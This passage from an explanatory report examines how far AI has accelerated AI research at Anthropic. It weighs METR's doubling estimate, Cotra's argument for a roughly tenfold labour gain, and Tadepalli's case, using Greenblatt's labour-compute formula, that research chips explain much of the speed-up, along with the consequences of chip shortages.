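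The doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The measurements also mainly cover well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani quote METR's view that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training.

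Even so, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. *METR Time Horizons* had guessed that models would need horizons of about six months, or 1,000 hours, to double the pace of a company's research. Public models had reached only 27 hours when METR published its assessment, though Anthropic's internal models were probably ahead. If AI can double the pace of research with horizons this short, it does not have to match whole teams before doing so.

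Cotra argues that researchers would have to work far more than twice as fast to double the pace of AI progress. That progress comes from both better algorithms and more training computation, so if only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate of the required speed-up to about tenfold.

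She compares this to researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which fits her estimate, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026 and warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain.

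If the gain keeps growing as models improve, better models will speed up research, which will produce better models sooner. Cotra's simplest extrapolation of this process reaches superintelligence within a year. METR measured its 3.6-month doubling time in late 2026, so that figure already includes whatever help AI was giving and should not be halved to account for research having become twice as fast. The dates in the table would come earlier only if research sped up further.

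### Experiments need chips too

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that METR's estimate of AI's share of the acceleration, 80%, is too high. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more chips for their experiments. When he counts that computing separately, AI's share falls below 50%. METR had ruled out the computing used to train models, which is separate from the computing used for experiments.

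He uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

Doubling the rate would require 3.5 times as much labour if research computing stayed fixed, but only twice as much if computing doubled too.

Anthropic's computing budget has grown, but it was also growing about fourfold a year in earlier years. Steady growth helps explain why progress continued, but not why it sped up. Tadepalli's explanation therefore holds only if the computing used for research grew faster than before, and the company's total spending is not enough to establish that.

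The formula also suggests how much a chip shortage would slow AI research. If people did the work, a company that lost half of its research chips could keep the same labour, and progress would slow by 27%. If AI did all the labour, and the company lost half the chips it used for labour and half those it used for experiments, progress would slow by 50%.

A halt in the growth of computing would harm software progress less than a cut would. If the number of chips stopped growing, but better algorithms tripled the number of AI researchers each chip could run every year, the rate of software progress would still rise by a factor of 1.8 a year, minus whatever was lost as ideas became harder to find. Greenblatt's formula may overstate this rise, because it allows labour to replace experiments without limit. If some ideas can be tested only in large training runs, extra researchers would eventually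 have to wait for chips.

Even if AI research advances quickly enough to overcome the shortage of chips for training, it could make the shortage of AI workers worse. A developer that gives more chips to its own automated researchers has fewer to rent out to firms like the software team's employer. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 post by Greenblatt, suggests how valuable those researchers might be. It defines a fourfold gain as being worth as much to a company as having its technical staff work four hours in every hour, without tiring. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level then. If the gain has since reached tenfold, as Cotra estimates, outside customers may have to pay a great deal for scarce chips that Anthropic could otherwise use for its own research.
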